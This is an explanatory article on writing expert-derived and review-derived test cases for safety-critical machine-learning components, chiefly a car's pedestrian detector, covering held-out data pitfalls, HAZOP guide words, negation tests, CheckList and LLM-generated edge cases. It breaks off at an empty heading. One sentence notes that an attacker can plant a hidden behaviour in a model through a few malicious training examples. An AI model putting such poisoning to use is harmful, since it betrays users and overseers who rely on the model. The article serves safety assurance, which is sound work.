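# Test cases built from expert knowledge and from model review in the safety assurance of machine learning

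## What these test cases are and why held-out data is not enough

A machine-learning component, such as a car's pedestrian detector or a classifier that sorts medical scans into benign and malignant, learns its behaviour from data and works as part of a larger system. Engineers usually test it on labelled examples kept back from training. Where a failure could hurt someone, safety engineers add two kinds of test: cases that experts write from their knowledge of the task and its hazards, and cases that reviewers write after examining the trained model or its data and finding a likely weakness. A certifier, the authority or independent assessor who judges the evidence, then decides whether this testing is sufficient.

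### Training and held-out data

To build a pedestrian detector, engineers start with images in which people have drawn a box round every pedestrian. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from those labels. A model can do well on its training images by memorising them (overfitting), so a good score on those images proves little. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to produce safety evidence for learned components, therefore describes two data sets. Developers use one for training and for frequent checks during training. The other, the verification set, can go to an independent team after training.

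Scoring a detector takes a rule for what counts as a detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, count a pedestrian as found when the predicted box and the labelled box overlap by at least half, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The miss rate follows:

miss rate = missed pedestrians ÷ (detected pedestrians + missed pedestrians)

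Data-driven testing means running the component on held-out data and reporting rates like this one, over the whole set or over parts of it.

### A running example

This example and its figures are invented. A car has a camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking in towns at speeds up to 50 km/h. An encounter is an occasion when a pedestrian is in the car's path or about to enter it, and the detector misses the encounter if it does not report the person in time for the car to brake. The detector must miss no more than 1 encounter in 1,000. The stated conditions in which it should work, called its operational design domain, vary in five ways.

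| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Pedestrian type | adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle |
| Occlusion | fully visible, partly hidden, mostly hidden |
| Background | plain, cluttered |

That makes 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations. A stratum is a subset of situations that share some of these conditions, such as night and rain. The target applies to encounters, whereas published miss rates usually apply to pedestrians in single images. A moving car's camera records the same person many times, so one figure cannot be converted directly into the other.

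A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a real pedestrian emergency-braking component. Besides ordinary unit tests of the code, the test plan includes automatic checks on the data set, tests of the trained model that are independent of its development, and tests of the whole braking function in a simulator.

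### Three sources of test cases

The practical guidance *Verification of the learned model*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, describes test cases as specially formed inputs, or sequences of inputs, whose outputs the tester checks against predefined expected results. A held-out image with its label fits that description loosely. It has an expected result, but nobody chose it for a purpose, since the camera car recorded it by chance.

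An expert constructs each test case for a reason. In the running example, a safety engineer might specify a road worker in reflective clothing at night, because road workers stand in the road and their clothing looks unlike what most pedestrians wear. The expected result is that the system detects the worker in time to brake.

A model-review-based test case comes from examining the component itself. Suppose a reviewer examines which parts of the image most affect the detector's output and finds that the white stripes of a crossing matter nearly as much as the person standing on them. The reviewer then writes a case with the same person 30 metres from any crossing. A hazard analysis might not have produced this case, and the held-out score did not reveal the detector's reliance on the stripes.

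### How held-out data misleads

Held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so the two share the same flaws. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces the errors of learned vision systems to gaps in the training data, a tendency to favour common cases over uncommon ones, accidental correlations, and labelling mistakes. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If the bears in the held-out photographs also stand in snow, that system passes its test. Ashmore and colleagues describe a medical case in which patient identifiers happen to have distinctive values for people already diagnosed with the disease. A model that relies on the identifier does well on held-out records but is useless for new patients.

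The training and held-out sets share labelling choices in the same way. A person walking astride a bicycle could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. If the labellers always chose "cyclist", a pedestrian detector that ignores such people is not penalised on either set.

A separate data set, gathered by other people in other places, gives some protection. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, recommends using one for at least part of the measurement to guard against shortcuts like the snow example, though it concedes that the cost may be considerable. But a second set collected to the same brief can have the same omissions. Car testing provides a close example. In the standard pedestrian test of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing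 may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes trials of three 2023 models with other clothes. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow down under any of the three levels of street lighting. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night-time evaluation. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped short of the dummy in every trial but one.

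These were track tests of complete braking systems, and IIHS does not know why two of them failed, so the failures cannot be attributed to a learned component. The results do show how a fixed test condition can hide a fault for years. Later tests by the motoring organisation AAA were just as uneven. Overall night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025, but high-visibility clothing at night improved avoidance in some systems and caused a complete loss of detection in others, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

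Averages cause trouble of their own. Say the invented detector faces 20,000 held-out encounters and misses 16. That is 0.8 in 1,000, within the target. Say also that 100 of the encounters involve a child at night in rain, and that 8 of the 16 misses fall among them. The miss rate for those children is 8 percent, eighty times the limit, and the overall figure gives no sign of it. The overall figure also depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. If the car goes on sale in a place where such encounters make up 3 percent of the total, and not half a percent, the same detector misses about 2.8 in 1,000 and fails. (A stratum of 100 encounters would also be far too small to demonstrate 1 in 1,000 even with no misses.)

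Real detectors show this pattern too, though it is less stark. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. They found more misses among people with their legs together, with straight elbows, or seen from the side, which is how a driver sees someone crossing the road. Hidden lower-body joints hurt detection more than a hidden head or upper body. At a mid-range confidence threshold, the best detector missed 8.1 percent of pedestrians overall, and its miss rate was nearly 9 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. They also cite earlier work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

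Some misses also matter more than others, but an overall miss rate weights them all equally. It counts a distant pedestrian behind a parked van the same as one in plain view just in front of the car. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts labelled pedestrians into five groups: hidden by the surroundings, hidden by other pedestrians, hidden by both, unhidden in the foreground, and unhidden in the background.

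### The argument from Google Research

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues at Google (2021) take this criticism further in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*. They argue that the problem is testing against a reference distribution at all, and that the habit actively discourages developers from looking for other failures. They reason that a score over a data set weights every example equally, so it responds most to common situations and least to rare ones. The score ignores context, so a missed stop sign counts the same with or without a cyclist nearby. It also treats all errors alike, although misclassifying a drinks can on the road is trivial compared with misclassifying a pedestrian. A system with 99 percent accuracy may therefore have severe faults in the remaining 1 percent. Once developers have the score, nothing prompts them to ask which examples failed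 or whether the failures have something in common.

They think the criticism also applies to research on distribution shift, where a component receives data unlike its training data, because this research mostly replaces one reference distribution with another. They recommend borrowing from software engineering, where a programmer writing a unit test picks a small piece of code, thinks of a way it could fail, and states the right answer beforehand. Testers of learned models could do the same for corner cases specific to the task, and rank each test by the severity of failing it.

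The paper supports its claim about discouragement with argument and examples, but it has no measurements of how developers work. One reply is to keep the held-out data and break the results down by subgroup, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues accept that this helps. But it only works for attributes that someone has thought of and labelled, and for subgroups with enough examples. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, for instance, could study leg position because their data set already came with 17 marked body points for each pedestrian. Breaking down the results also cannot test situations that are absent from the data.

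### When the requirement itself is wrong

Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct a misunderstanding of the task. In ordinary software, engineers break each requirement into smaller written ones that others can read and challenge. A learned component has no such chain of requirements. Its training data acts as the specification, as the National Academies put it, and that specification is always incomplete. The Safety Critical Systems Club adds that the requirements are only implicit in the data, so neither developers nor other stakeholders can review them directly. Ashmore and colleagues list what can follow from a misunderstanding at this stage: unrepresentative data, a loss function that does not capture the intended goal, and design trade-offs that turn out badly in use. Held-out data selected and labelled under the same misunderstanding will not reveal it, because the labels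 will match the model's outputs.

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is the best-known example of such a gap. A test car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, on a route Uber's test fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movements, which it needed to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

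Dropping the movement record was a decision about tracking, so the crash was only partly a failure of learned perception. Even so, fifty thousand trips had not led the company to correct an assumption that a road-safety specialist could have challenged after reading one sentence of the design. As one safeguard, the National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and compare them.

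### The framework of Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson

The 2019 survey by Ashmore and colleagues offers a framework for using constructed tests alongside held-out data in a safety argument. Its contribution was to combine existing ideas in a single account of the whole process, from collecting data to deployment. Among the methods it reviews is DeepTest, a 2018 tool that adds synthetic fog and lens distortion to driving images. Other ideas of this kind had appeared a few months before the survey in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (January 2019), guidance to which Ashmore contributed. Under that guidance, developers should identify typical errors of machine learning and consider coverage, the share of some stated set of things that the tests exercise, for both the inputs and the model's internals. The guidance illustrates testing by negation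 with a pedestrian detector, which is given images that should count as containing pedestrians, images that might, and images that definitely should not.

The input domain of a machine learning component is everything it can accept. If it accepts greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, each with 256 possible values, there are 256 to the power 65,536 possible images. That number has more than 157,000 digits, and nearly all of the images are meaningless noise. The input domain contains three smaller domains. The operational domain contains the inputs that the component may receive in its intended use, the failure domain those it may receive when something else in the system has broken, and the adversarial domain those it may receive when somebody attacks it. Ashmore and colleagues place a fly on the camera lens in the operational domain, because it is an effect of the environment, and a cracked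 lens in the failure domain, because the crack is a state of the system.

Ordinary held-out data comes only from the part of the operational domain that the collectors reached. For the invented detector, it would contain plenty of adults in daylight, few children in fog, probably no cracked lenses, and no stickers designed to fool the model. Somebody has to construct the rare and missing cases. The survey allows the verification set to include examples chosen to demonstrate some point, even ones that would be out of place in the training data.

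The survey then borrows the distinction between normal and robustness testing from conventional safety-critical software. Normal testing checks typical behaviour, using inputs mainly from the operational domain and some from the other two. An example is testing the detector on a wheelchair user at dusk. Robustness testing is meant to provoke bad behaviour and may use anything in the input domain, including nonsense. An example is feeding the detector a frame of random pixels to see whether it reports a pedestrian.

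According to Ashmore and colleagues, writing either kind of test case takes two sorts of knowledge. Knowledge of the application lets testers spell out what a requirement leaves implicit. For example, "detect pedestrians" does not mention people who use wheelchairs or push bicycles, and a machine-learning engineer may not think of them. Knowing the application also keeps the tests relevant, since tolerating changes in weather matters more for a car than tolerating changes in image contrast. Knowledge of the learning technology lets testers check for faults that a road-safety specialist would have no reason to suspect, such as overfitting or sensitivity to tiny image changes that can make a model confidently wrong. Expert-constructed cases draw mostly on knowledge of the application, while model-review-based cases draw mostly on knowledge of the technology.

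Knowledge of the technology is much scarcer. Testers of conventional software can draw on decades of recorded mistakes, such as buffer overruns and numeric overflow. For machine learning, Ashmore and colleagues could name only a few typical errors, with little understanding of how to detect or correct them, and they listed this as an open challenge. Three years later, the Safety Critical Systems Club had a somewhat longer list, which included overfitting, adversarial examples, wrong labels, too few rare events in the training data, and leakage of information that the component will not have in service. That is still a short list to test from, so a reviewer looking for a particular detector's weaknesses has to examine that detector and its data.

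## Deriving test cases from safety requirements and expert knowledge

An expert-constructed test case starts from something that could go wrong. Safety engineers get from there to a written test in six steps:

1. State the hazard and the safety requirement meant to prevent it.
2. List the triggering conditions: conditions in the environment that can set off unsafe behaviour although no part has broken.
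3. Divide each condition into classes whose members the system should treat alike.
4. Pick values at the edges of the classes.
5. Add cases that experienced people suspect will fail.
6. Record each test with its input, expected result, tolerance, reason and a link to the requirement.

In the running example, the hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. The requirement is that the detector reports the pedestrian in time, and testing this requires a numerical limit. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres per second. Suppose half a second passes between the detector's report and the start of braking, and the car then decelerates at 8 m/s² on a dry road or 5 m/s² on a wet one.

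stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

This comes to 19.0 metres on a dry road and 26.2 metres on a wet one. With these distances rounded up, the detector must report a pedestrian before the car is within 20 metres in the dry or 27 metres in the wet.

### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for systems that can be unsafe without any part failing. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) describe how the standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups, by whether each is known and whether it is hazardous. Experts can write tests for the known hazardous scenarios. They also search for triggering conditions to try to move scenarios from the unknown hazardous group to the known hazardous group.

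A triggering condition does harm by exposing a weakness in the system. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead on a curved road, which the radar detects late. Writing down the weakness as well as the condition helps because the expert then has to explain why a bend should cause problems for this particular system.

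The weakness of a learned component often lies in its training data. *PCICF* (2025) reports that ISO 21448 describes a detection algorithm that ignores a person on a skateboard because they move faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data. This scenario is called unknown even though engineers are familiar with skateboarders. Kaushik Madala, a safety engineer interviewed in UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, thinks people often misunderstand the term. In his view, the aim is to reduce what is unknown to the vehicle, which does not automatically have an engineer's knowledge.

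### Equivalence classes and boundary values

An equivalence class is a group of inputs that a tester expects the system to treat alike, so one member can stand for the rest. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a lecture in Carnegie Mellon University's course Machine Learning in Production, gives the example of a function that returns the next day's date. Leap years form one class and ordinary years another, and months fall into classes by their length. The tester picks a value from each class and combines these values. Mistakes often occur at the edges of a class, so the tester also tries boundary values. If a bus ride is free for children under 2 and half price for those under 18, the tester tries ages 1, 2, 17 and 18.

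Images are harder to divide into classes because nobody can define mathematically which of them show a tree. Experts therefore group images by what is in the scene rather than by pixel values, as in the five conditions listed for the invented detector. They are guessing that the detector treats all the images in a class alike, and the guess can be wrong, as it would have been for clothing in the IIHS trials.

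In ordinary software, a boundary value usually matches a line of code, such as a check that the speed is no more than 50 km/h. The software around the invented car's detector has checks like this, so 49, 50 and 51 km/h are sensible speeds to test. But if experts draw the line between "partly hidden" and "mostly hidden" at 50 percent, there is no reason to expect a learned detector's behaviour to change there. The tester learns more by hiding the pedestrian a little more each time until detection fails, then checking whether the requirement allows a failure at that point.

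### Guide words and CV-HAZOP

Experts asked to list everything that could go wrong soon run out of ideas. Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, gives them prompts. Analysts split a system into parts, list each part's parameters, and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to every parameter. They then ask what each resulting deviation would mean.

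In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision. They followed the light from its source, through air and off objects, to the camera and the algorithm, and divided this path into seven parts with 52 parameters. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations to consider. The work took a year and produced 947 entries. The first four columns of the table simplify entries from their paper and from the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, and the last column applies them to the invented detector.

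| Part and parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Possible hazard | Test idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources, intensity | More | A light is stronger than expected | Overexposure | Adult in front of oncoming headlights |
| Light sources, number | More | There are more lights than expected | Too few shadows for algorithms that use them | Child beside a floodlit sports ground |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The system takes a mirrored scene for a real one | Person reflected in the side of a bus |
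| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Objects stand at regular intervals | The system confuses one object with another | Adult standing in a row of bollards |

Zendel and colleagues then applied the list to stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates depth from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant. In KITTI, a widely used dataset of street scenes, they found only 76 of the 289, and the two indoor datasets they examined contained even fewer. All three datasets largely lacked effects of several light sources, the air and the sensor.

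They also tested whether the hazards affected performance, and found that six algorithms had error rates 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the areas experts had marked as hazardous as in the whole image. Boxes of the same size placed at random had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the marked areas does not explain the result. The KITTI figures are less reliable because much of the reference data is missing there. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) reports a similar pattern with nine algorithms and five data sets. These results are good evidence that experts with a checklist can predict where stereo matching will make more errors. However, the 2015 algorithms were hand-designed, and learned detectors may have difficulty in other areas.

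### Error guessing and accident reports

In error guessing, a tester writes cases that experience suggests the system will fail. For example, hidden legs caused trouble in the study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, so a tester might specify a person pushing a wheeled bin that hides both legs. The Carnegie Mellon lecturers recommend a related practice from ordinary software, adding a test for every bug that developers find and fix. This only works if the developers can tell what happened. The Safety Critical Systems Club therefore suggests treating failures found during development as practice incidents, to check that the system records enough to reconstruct its behaviour.

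Accident reports can reveal a false assumption that experts share, which asking more experts does not do. Madala has found that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, yet about 18 percent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen on freeways and highways. The Tempe crash is evidence against a similar assumption, that people cross only at marked crossings. It can be used directly as a test case in which a person pushes a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road at night.

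Most accident statistics describe cars with human drivers. A tester can use them to identify where pedestrians are at risk, but they are a poor guide to what causes detector errors.

### Negation tests

A detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would pass all the tests so far. Negation tests catch this fault. The tester writes them by reversing the requirement, so that the detector must not report a pedestrian where there is none. The Safety Critical Systems Club considers this an easy way to generate powerful test cases. For the invented car, possible test inputs include a life-size photograph on a bus shelter, a shop-window mannequin and a coat on a railing.

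False detections can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for a photograph may be hit from behind. Developers can reduce them by making the system reject more of its uncertain detections, but it will then also reject some correct ones. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes this trade-off for a detector that finds cars with LiDAR, a laser-based distance sensor. Developers need tests for both missed and false detections to see how changing the rejection threshold affects each.

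Some images are borderline. A person sitting in a parked car with the door open, for example, might count as a pedestrian. Someone has to decide what the detector should do with these images before the test runs. Otherwise the tester will be tempted to accept whatever the detector does.

### Quality attribute scenarios

A requirement such as "the detector shall cope with blur" has no clear way to fail. Software architects make such wishes testable with quality attribute scenarios, which have six parts. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, adapted the method to learned models at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh. Madala mentions that a car's camera images may blur at higher speeds. As a scenario for the invented car, that becomes:

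| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | What reaches the system | A blurred image of an adult crossing |
| Source | Where it comes from | The camera of a car moving at 50 km/h |
| Environment | The circumstances | An unlit street on a dry night |
| Artifact | The thing under test | The pedestrian detector |
| Response | What should happen | The detector reports the adult |
| Response measure | How the tester judges it | The report comes before the car is within 20 metres |

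The tester uses the stimulus and its source to decide what data to find or make. The response and its measure become the measurement and the pass condition, and the environment becomes the context that the tester must reproduce.

Brower-Sinning and colleagues work through the example of an app that identifies flowers in a botanical garden. One scenario requires at least 90 percent accuracy in every section of the garden, so high accuracy among the roses cannot make up for low accuracy among the succulents. Another limits the model to 30 percent of the processor and 512 MB of memory on small devices that the garden lends to visitors. Measuring accuracy would not show whether the model exceeds these limits.

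The blur scenario is less convincing. It requires the model to identify blurred flowers as often as sharp ones, and the two rates are compared with a statistical test at the 5 percent significance level. With few images, such a test will rarely detect a real difference, so a small data set makes it easier for the model to pass. For a safety requirement, it would be better to set the largest acceptable drop in the identification rate beforehand and collect enough images to detect it.

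Tolerances may also have to differ between conditions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* introduces a statistical test of whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. In two of its examples, a threshold chosen under one condition accepted a wrong detection under a different condition. A threshold chosen for the actual condition would have rejected it.

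Several teams in one organisation adopted the scenario method after many of their models had failed during integration and operation. They told Brower-Sinning and colleagues that the method uncovered more requirements and caught failures earlier. These reports are encouraging, but there was no comparison group.

### CheckList and the testing of capabilities

Testers of language models often begin with a list of capabilities that the task demands. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, set this out in a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid with capabilities as its rows, such as handling typing errors, names or the word "not". The columns are three types of test:

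- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. A model that judges whether a text is positive or negative should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant and expects the same output, for instance after swapping one city's name for another. For a pedestrian detector, the tester might change the colour of a coat.
- A directional test makes a change whose effect is known. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make the model rate it as more positive.

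Ribeiro and colleagues tried such tests on commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. When the negation came at the end of the sentence, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the models failed between 90 and 100 percent of the time. Those models are out of date, and the figures do not apply to current ones. A result for BERT, one of the research models, remains more relevant. BERT was 91.5 percent accurate on the held-out sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 74 percent of the cases in one simple negation test. Breaking down held-out data by subgroup would have missed this fault.

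They also ran a user study with 18 people who had at least intermediate experience of language processing. Each spent two hours testing a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. One group of six had no further guidance, a second had the list of capabilities, and a third had the list and a tool that generated many sentences from a template. These are the averages per person:

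| | No guidance | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or more out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in serious bugs found came with the list alone. The templates produced far more test cases but few additional bugs. The groups were small and the testers rated their own findings, though a newcomer who re-rated them reached nearly the same totals. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial models devised about 30 tests and found many previously unknown bugs in a product it had already tested extensively.

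*AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that others have since adapted the method to hate speech, clinical text and 12 languages. The user study also supports the idea behind CV-HAZOP, since both methods use a list of prompts to take testers beyond the first things they think of.

### Choosing and questioning experts

CV-HAZOP is also a useful model for organising the experts. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, it was carried out by nine computer vision experts who also had experience in testing and analysis. At least three of the paper's authors covered each part of the system. They worked through the combinations separately, then met to compare and discuss results. Working separately first matters because the first suggestion in a meeting tends to steer the others.

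They kept a combination if any contributor could find a meaningful interpretation of it. This rule is better than a majority vote for finding hazards, because a vote could discard a hazard that only one person had the experience to recognise, while an unnecessary entry just takes some time to filter out later.

For the invented detector, the group might include a road-safety specialist, a camera engineer, a brake engineer, a machine-learning engineer and someone who uses a wheelchair. Concrete questions get better answers than "What could go wrong?" An interviewer might ask where in the town people step out from behind something, or when a driver last failed to notice the wheelchair user. Some knowledge is hard to put into words, so the Carnegie Mellon lecturers also suggest watching experts at work, such as radiologists looking for cancer.

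Experts will disagree about expected results. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, noticed that people testing language models struggled to decide whether an output was a problem, and suggested a broader discussion among stakeholders. Suppose the road-safety specialist wants the detector to report a person standing at the kerb, while the brake engineer fears that the car will then brake at every bus stop. The test record should state both positions, the decision (perhaps to report the person but brake only if they move towards the road), who made it and why. If nobody can settle the disagreement, the case should not count as a pass or a failure.

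### What experts leave out

Testers tend to keep exploring the same ideas. Yang and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to test a language model that judged people's stances on feminism and climate change. Each student spent half an hour using Weaver, a tool that suggests related concepts drawn from another language model, and half an hour without it. Without Weaver, the students increasingly refined ideas they had already had. With it, they identified 57.6 percent more concepts worth testing, spread over 47.7 percent more clusters of related ideas.

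But the students found about 11 failing cases per session with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect the broader search to find more failures in longer sessions, which they did not test. The suggestions also influenced which topics students explored, as those who used Weaver rarely explored some topics that the others had thought of, such as science and engineering.

For pedestrian detection, Weaver's generated list contained 91.8 percent of 146 concepts that earlier researchers had collected. Across the four tasks that Yang and colleagues examined, some of the missing concepts were combinations whose parts were already on the list, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. Guide words have the same limitation, because analysts mostly apply one word to one parameter at a time. For example, an expert may list "child", "night" and "rain" without listing a child at night in rain.

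Experts can also easily mistake what is difficult for people for what is difficult for a model. Reflective strips make a person easier for a driver to see at night, so before the IIHS trials an expert would have had little reason to suspect that they would cause failures. BERT similarly has trouble with "not", a word people find easy. Learned models can rely on features that people do not notice, so a test set should include many cases that look too easy to fail. Reviewers can also look for unusual cases by measuring their distance from the training data, which does not depend on human intuition about difficulty.

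### Edge cases written by AI agents

Even a good description, such as "obstacles crowded around the start", has to become a list of positions and sizes before it can serve as a test. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, automated this step at the University of York with two language models running on a laptop. They tested a simulated robot that had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting obstacles.

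The first language model receives written descriptions of the room, the robot, the requirements and the task, and generates layouts as coordinates. The second criticises each layout, and the first revises it. Ordinary software checks the format, and a simulator runs the robot through each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or visits less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the program prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for different ones.

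Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts made in this way with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed roughly four fifths of its runs on the random layouts. On the language model's layouts, it succeeded less often, collided more and usually took longer routes. However, these layouts covered less of the room. The model tended to put obstacles along the eight compass directions and in shapes such as arcs and diamonds.

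It also tended to use the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. Crowded rooms are harder, so crowding rather than clever placement may explain some of the additional failures. Random layouts that always had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have separated the two explanations, but neither random generator fixed the counts at those values. Hodge and colleagues recommend random layouts for breadth and layouts generated by language models for hard cases. That seems right, though the experiment does not establish how much the language models add.

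A person still has several things to check:

- Some layouts had more than the 10 obstacles allowed, despite explicit instructions. A failure there may lie outside the conditions in which the robot is meant to work.
- The list of triggering conditions includes tiles behind gaps narrower than the robot. No robot could squeeze through, so someone must decide whether the right behaviour is to find another way or to stop safely.
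- The text that comes with a layout can mislead. In the layout with the lowest reward, the text promised a clear path at the start and fewer crashes, but the robot collided 89 times in 50 runs. Another layout supposedly blocked the most direct routes, and the robot had no collisions at all. Since Hodge and colleagues use these texts to identify triggering conditions, an engineer should look at the layout too.
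- The causes of failure are provisional. Hodge and colleagues blame one group of failures on the lack of a rear-facing sensor, but they did not keep the detailed logs that could confirm it.

The method also depends on the written descriptions, so any wrong assumptions the experts make in them may carry over into the layouts. So far the method covers only stationary obstacles, which leaves out most of what makes pedestrians difficult.

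Testers elsewhere report similar problems. *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2025) describes interviews with 15 practitioners, nine of whom had seen language models produce wrong, incomplete or inconsistent test material. Three worried that relying on the models' suggestions would weaken testers' judgement. Overall, the practitioners favoured partial automation, with people still doing the reasoning.

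### Six test cases from one hazard

For the invented car, the hazard leads to two requirements. Under R1, the detector must report every pedestrian in the car's path, or about to enter it, before the car is within 20 metres of them on a dry road or 27 metres on a wet one. Under R2, the detector must not make the car brake where there is no pedestrian. The car approaches at 50 km/h unless the table gives another speed.

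| Test | Input | Expected result | Tolerance | Reason | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wheelchair user crossing at dusk, dry road | Report before 20 m | No late report in 20 varied runs | Equivalence class: a seated person has a different outline | R1 |
| 2 | Adult crossing on a clear, dry night; car at 49, 50 and 51 km/h | Report before 20 m at each speed | No late report at 49 or 50; engineers investigate any at 51 | Boundary value: the stated conditions end at 50 km/h | R1 |
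| 3 | Adult pushing a wheeled bin that hides both legs, by day, dry road | Report before 20 m | No late report in 20 varied runs | Error guessing: hidden legs hurt other detectors | R1 |
| 4 | Adult in front of oncoming headlights, night, rain | Report before 27 m | No late report in 20 varied runs | Guide word "more", applied to the intensity of a light | R1 |
| 5 | Adult pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing, night, dry road | Report before 20 m, kept up until the person is clear | The label may change to "cyclist", but the report may not lapse | Accident report: the Tempe crash | R1 |
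| 6 | Life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter, by day | No braking | A report in a single frame is acceptable if the car does not brake | Negation test | R2 |

The 20 runs have to vary, for instance in the person's clothes, position and walking speed. Madala points out that developers can make a learned model always give the same output for the same input, in which case repeating one image 20 times adds nothing. Twenty successful runs show only that the detector can handle the difficulty the expert wrote the test for, not that it meets the 1 in 1,000 limit.

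An engineer can also use the link column to look up a requirement and see which tests support it. Here R2 has only one test, and none of the six tests involves a child, fog or snow.

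## Reviewing the training data to find test cases

A reviewer tries to work out the requirements implicit in the training data: who counts as a pedestrian, in what conditions pedestrians appear, and who is missing. The National Academies recommend combining this bottom-up analysis of the data with a top-down analysis of the operational domain. Both are necessary because a reviewer is unlikely to notice that a condition such as snow is missing from the data without a list of conditions that includes it.

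Guide words help here too. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) suggests applying "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data set itself, which might show that night-time pedestrians are missing. The paper draws on ISO/PAS 8800, a car-industry document on the safety of AI, which lists properties a data set should have. These include completeness, meaning that the data covers the intended conditions and the safety-critical scenarios, and independence, meaning that information does not leak between the training and test sets.

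### How the data was collected

A review starts with the records of how the data was collected. The Safety Critical Systems Club calls for a documented collection process that takes account of conditions such as the weather. Data from an outside supplier needs further checks, because an attacker can plant a hidden behaviour in the model by adding a few malicious examples, and two organisations may use even a simple word like "speed" to mean different things.

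The records alone can suggest tests. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents more than 28,000 labelled images of pedestrians, many of them with wheelchairs, walkers or canes. All the images were taken in one car park in Montreal on one partly cloudy day. The camera stood on a 4-metre pole, which suits research on fixed traffic cameras but is far above a car's windscreen. Graduate students who don't use mobility aids in daily life played the pedestrians, sharing three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes.

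If a team trained a car's detector on these images alone, a reviewer could immediately ask for tests with a camera at windscreen height, in rain, with people who use a wheelchair every day, and with other types of chair. Wheelchairs vary considerably, but Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, note that existing data sets record only that a wheelchair is present. They collected 467 images solely for evaluation and labelled each chair as manual or powered, along with the lighting, viewpoint and occlusion.

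### Counting conditions and pairs of conditions

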